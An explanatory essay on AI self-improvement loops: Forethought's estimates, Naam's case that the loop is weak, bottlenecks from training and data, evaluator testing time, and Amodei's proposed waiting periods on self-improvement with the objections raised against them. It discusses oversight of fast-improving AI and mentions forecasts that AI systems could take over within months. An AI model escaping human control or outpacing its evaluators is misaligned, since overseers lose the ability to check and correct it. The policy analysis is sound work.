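Researchers usually estimate λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values imply if researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1).

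| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 89% as long |
| 3.6 | 61% as long |

If each model generation represents two doublings, a value of 1.2 makes each cycle about 79% as long as the last, close to the opening example. At the low end of the range, cycles would get longer and an initial burst of progress would fade. Forethought therefore estimates only about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate once AI does all the research.

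Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient before it reaches its limits and the series of generations ends. That is about 20 to 53 doublings, or 10 to 27 generations of two doublings each. In the opening example, the one-month minimum delays the tenth generation by about a month, but it delays the twenty-seventh from month 20 to month 36. The minimum therefore matters most if software has a lot of room to improve.

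### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, the present one has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a model that made research 10% faster would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total speedup would level off at 12.5%. AI could still improve quickly, but only if people kept contributing to the improvement.

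Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they could complete 80% of tasks lasting about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July 2026 than their average for the year so far. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate on tasks lasting three hours. To build a successor, an agent would have to complete many research tasks in a row. If it succeeds at each one 86% of the time and doesn't notice and repair its mistakes, it completes ten in a row only 22% of the time.

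According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, that faster progress would need exponentially more computing and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas partly agree. They find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

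METR's later assessment of Anthropic contradicts Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated, although outsiders can't check most of the assessment's evidence. The success rates of OpenAI's agents had also risen by October. The formula already includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the outcome depends on whether that difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Naam accepts that AI can become superhuman in mathematics, because a computer can check proofs and produce unlimited practice. AI research is only partly like that, because a program can measure whether a change makes a small model more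 accurate, but not whether a line of research deserves a year's work.

Naam's figure and Forethought's may also describe different situations. Naam uses current data, gathered while AI agents still need people, whereas Forethought asks what happens once AI does all the research. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. The feedback loop could therefore look weak until AI takes over the last human steps. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the question needs better data.

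### The delays in software and chips

The software loop is the fastest of three loops that Forethought distinguishes. In one of the other two, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate alone | Chance together with the faster loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 50% |
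| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

These are rough judgements from March 2025, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, so people would have more time to respond to them. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it.

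Some software loops take only seconds. An agent can rewrite the program that supplies its tools and instructions, then use the new version immediately. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such loops would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

### Training time

A company that needs three months to train each model can shorten that time by using part of each gain in software efficiency to train faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) concludes that retraining would therefore slow the acceleration but not stop it. By its central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before research runs twice as fast, or six times if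 models have to be retrained, because one doubling goes into halving the training time.

The effect is larger if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet, with and without retraining. The table shows the months between full automation and the point where the spreadsheet's equations give infinite capability.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
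|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought calls this a rough research note. The model reaches an infinite endpoint only because it has no minimum cycle length, so that endpoint is not a literal prediction. Comparing the columns is more useful. In the middle row, long training runs extend five months to sixteen, which could give evaluators time to finish several reviews instead of one.

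A company can avoid some of the delay of training a new model from scratch by improving one it has already trained, through fine-tuning, better tools and more efficient ways of running it. Forethought expects retraining to slow progress much more if training doesn't divide well among many machines.

### Computing for experiments

The computing power available for experiments would limit research even if training took no time. Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a day. Ten times as many AI researchers could choose better experiments, or find smaller ones that answer the same question, but they would still share the same computers.

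Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that leading companies had a few hundred people working on software research, and that automation could quickly supply the equivalent of millions. Yet the estimates it cites for the initial speed-up range only from 2 to 20 times, partly because experiments and training runs take time. More chips would ease this limit, but producing them depends on the slower loops.

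### Slow feedback from the real world

Some skills require information that computers can't produce quickly. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Simulations avoid the wait where they are realistic enough. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. A program that diagnoses lung disease can't learn that way if the true diagnosis arrives months later.

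Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that data would slow the loop but not stop it. More efficient software needs less data to reach the same ability, so the loop doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of data. But once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer learn from their examples and has to create better training data itself. Progress may then level off on tasks that no program can score, even while AI research keeps speeding up.

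Evaluators face the same delay. They can run thousands of simulated conversations in a day, but they need at least three months to find out how a model affects people who use it for that long.

### How long evaluators have had

OpenAI appears to have shortened its testing time between 2023 and 2025. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release, but staff and outside groups had only days for some newer models. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could save a lot of time on known tests, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

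The evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by eleven weeks, so a team that examined one model at a time had at most eleven weeks for each. However, teams can overlap their work, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation.

Testing before release may also come too late. A company can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as training ends, weeks or months before the public sees it. For testing to control the generation cycle, evaluators would have to finish before that internal use begins.

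In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they could start earlier and examine training as well as finished models. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Earlier access gives evaluators more time without delaying the company, but only if their tests take no longer than training.

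### From opposing a slowdown to a 14-day wait

In January 2026 Amodei still considered a slowdown practically impossible, because authoritarian states would keep going if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, attributes his later change of position to faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei argues in his essay that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that present models can teach them much more, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

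The September plan calls for outside evaluators and for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The companies may need a government waiver, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Governments would then seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reports that Amodei also raised the possibility of a "speed limit" on self-improvement.

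On the same day, Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. OpenAI had already warned in its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that self-improvement could produce gains that "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) makes the speed limit on self-improvement more specific. It proposes a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. The law would also cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and wider limits on the pace of development. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day waiting period on its own, with an exemption for safety research.

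Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The delay pushes later models back by about six weeks, but only once, whereas a waiting period applies in every cycle.

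If the full wait had to pass between one generation and the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Either wait would stop the series in the opening example from converging, but only the longer one would cover a delay like the eight weeks OpenAI took to understand its agents' early warning signs.

The wait could have a smaller effect in practice, because the previous model can keep working on the successor and the successor's training can continue. A company might also release many small improvements, none of which counts as a significant advance. The rule therefore needs a clear threshold, and someone outside the company to check whether a model has crossed it.

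### Objections to the waiting period

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation far too short. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would instead add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do, and thinks it should stop regardless of what they do.

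Some rivals have not slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait that applied only in the United States could therefore use up much of that lead after a few generations. This is why Amodei links his proposals to tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

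Others distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a case-by-case licence, but Amodei's version would let an agency extend it.

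Some researchers doubt that there is anything to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called talk of self-improvement a "hype train", according to Scientific American. If the loop is as weak as Naam believes, a wait would barely delay progress, because a new model could contribute little to the next one that its predecessor could not. A wait would delay progress substantially only if new models greatly speed up research, which is also when evaluators most need the time.

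Legislation could also come too late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's concern that AI advances faster than legislators can act. He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. These would take effect sooner than laws, but a company could abandon them under pressure from competitors.

### Forecasts from 2026

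Amodei estimated in a January 2026 essay, quoted by Lockwood, that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. In June, Anthropic wrote that this was not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Naam said in September that he saw no evidence of a sudden explosion coming soon, although he expected AI to improve itself without human help eventually.

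In November, METR's assessment prompted several forecasts of shorter timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives slightly less than even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027. He would be surprised if AI were not close to this by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments slow development. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

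These forecasts concern different events, and several respond to the same report, so they do not independently confirm one another. Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted to that report, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they happen later.

Measurements may not establish in advance how short the cycle could become, because a few months of faster growth can't show whether it will continue. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Regulators could then compare each company's cycle with the time evaluators need, even while researchers disagree about how far generation times will fall.
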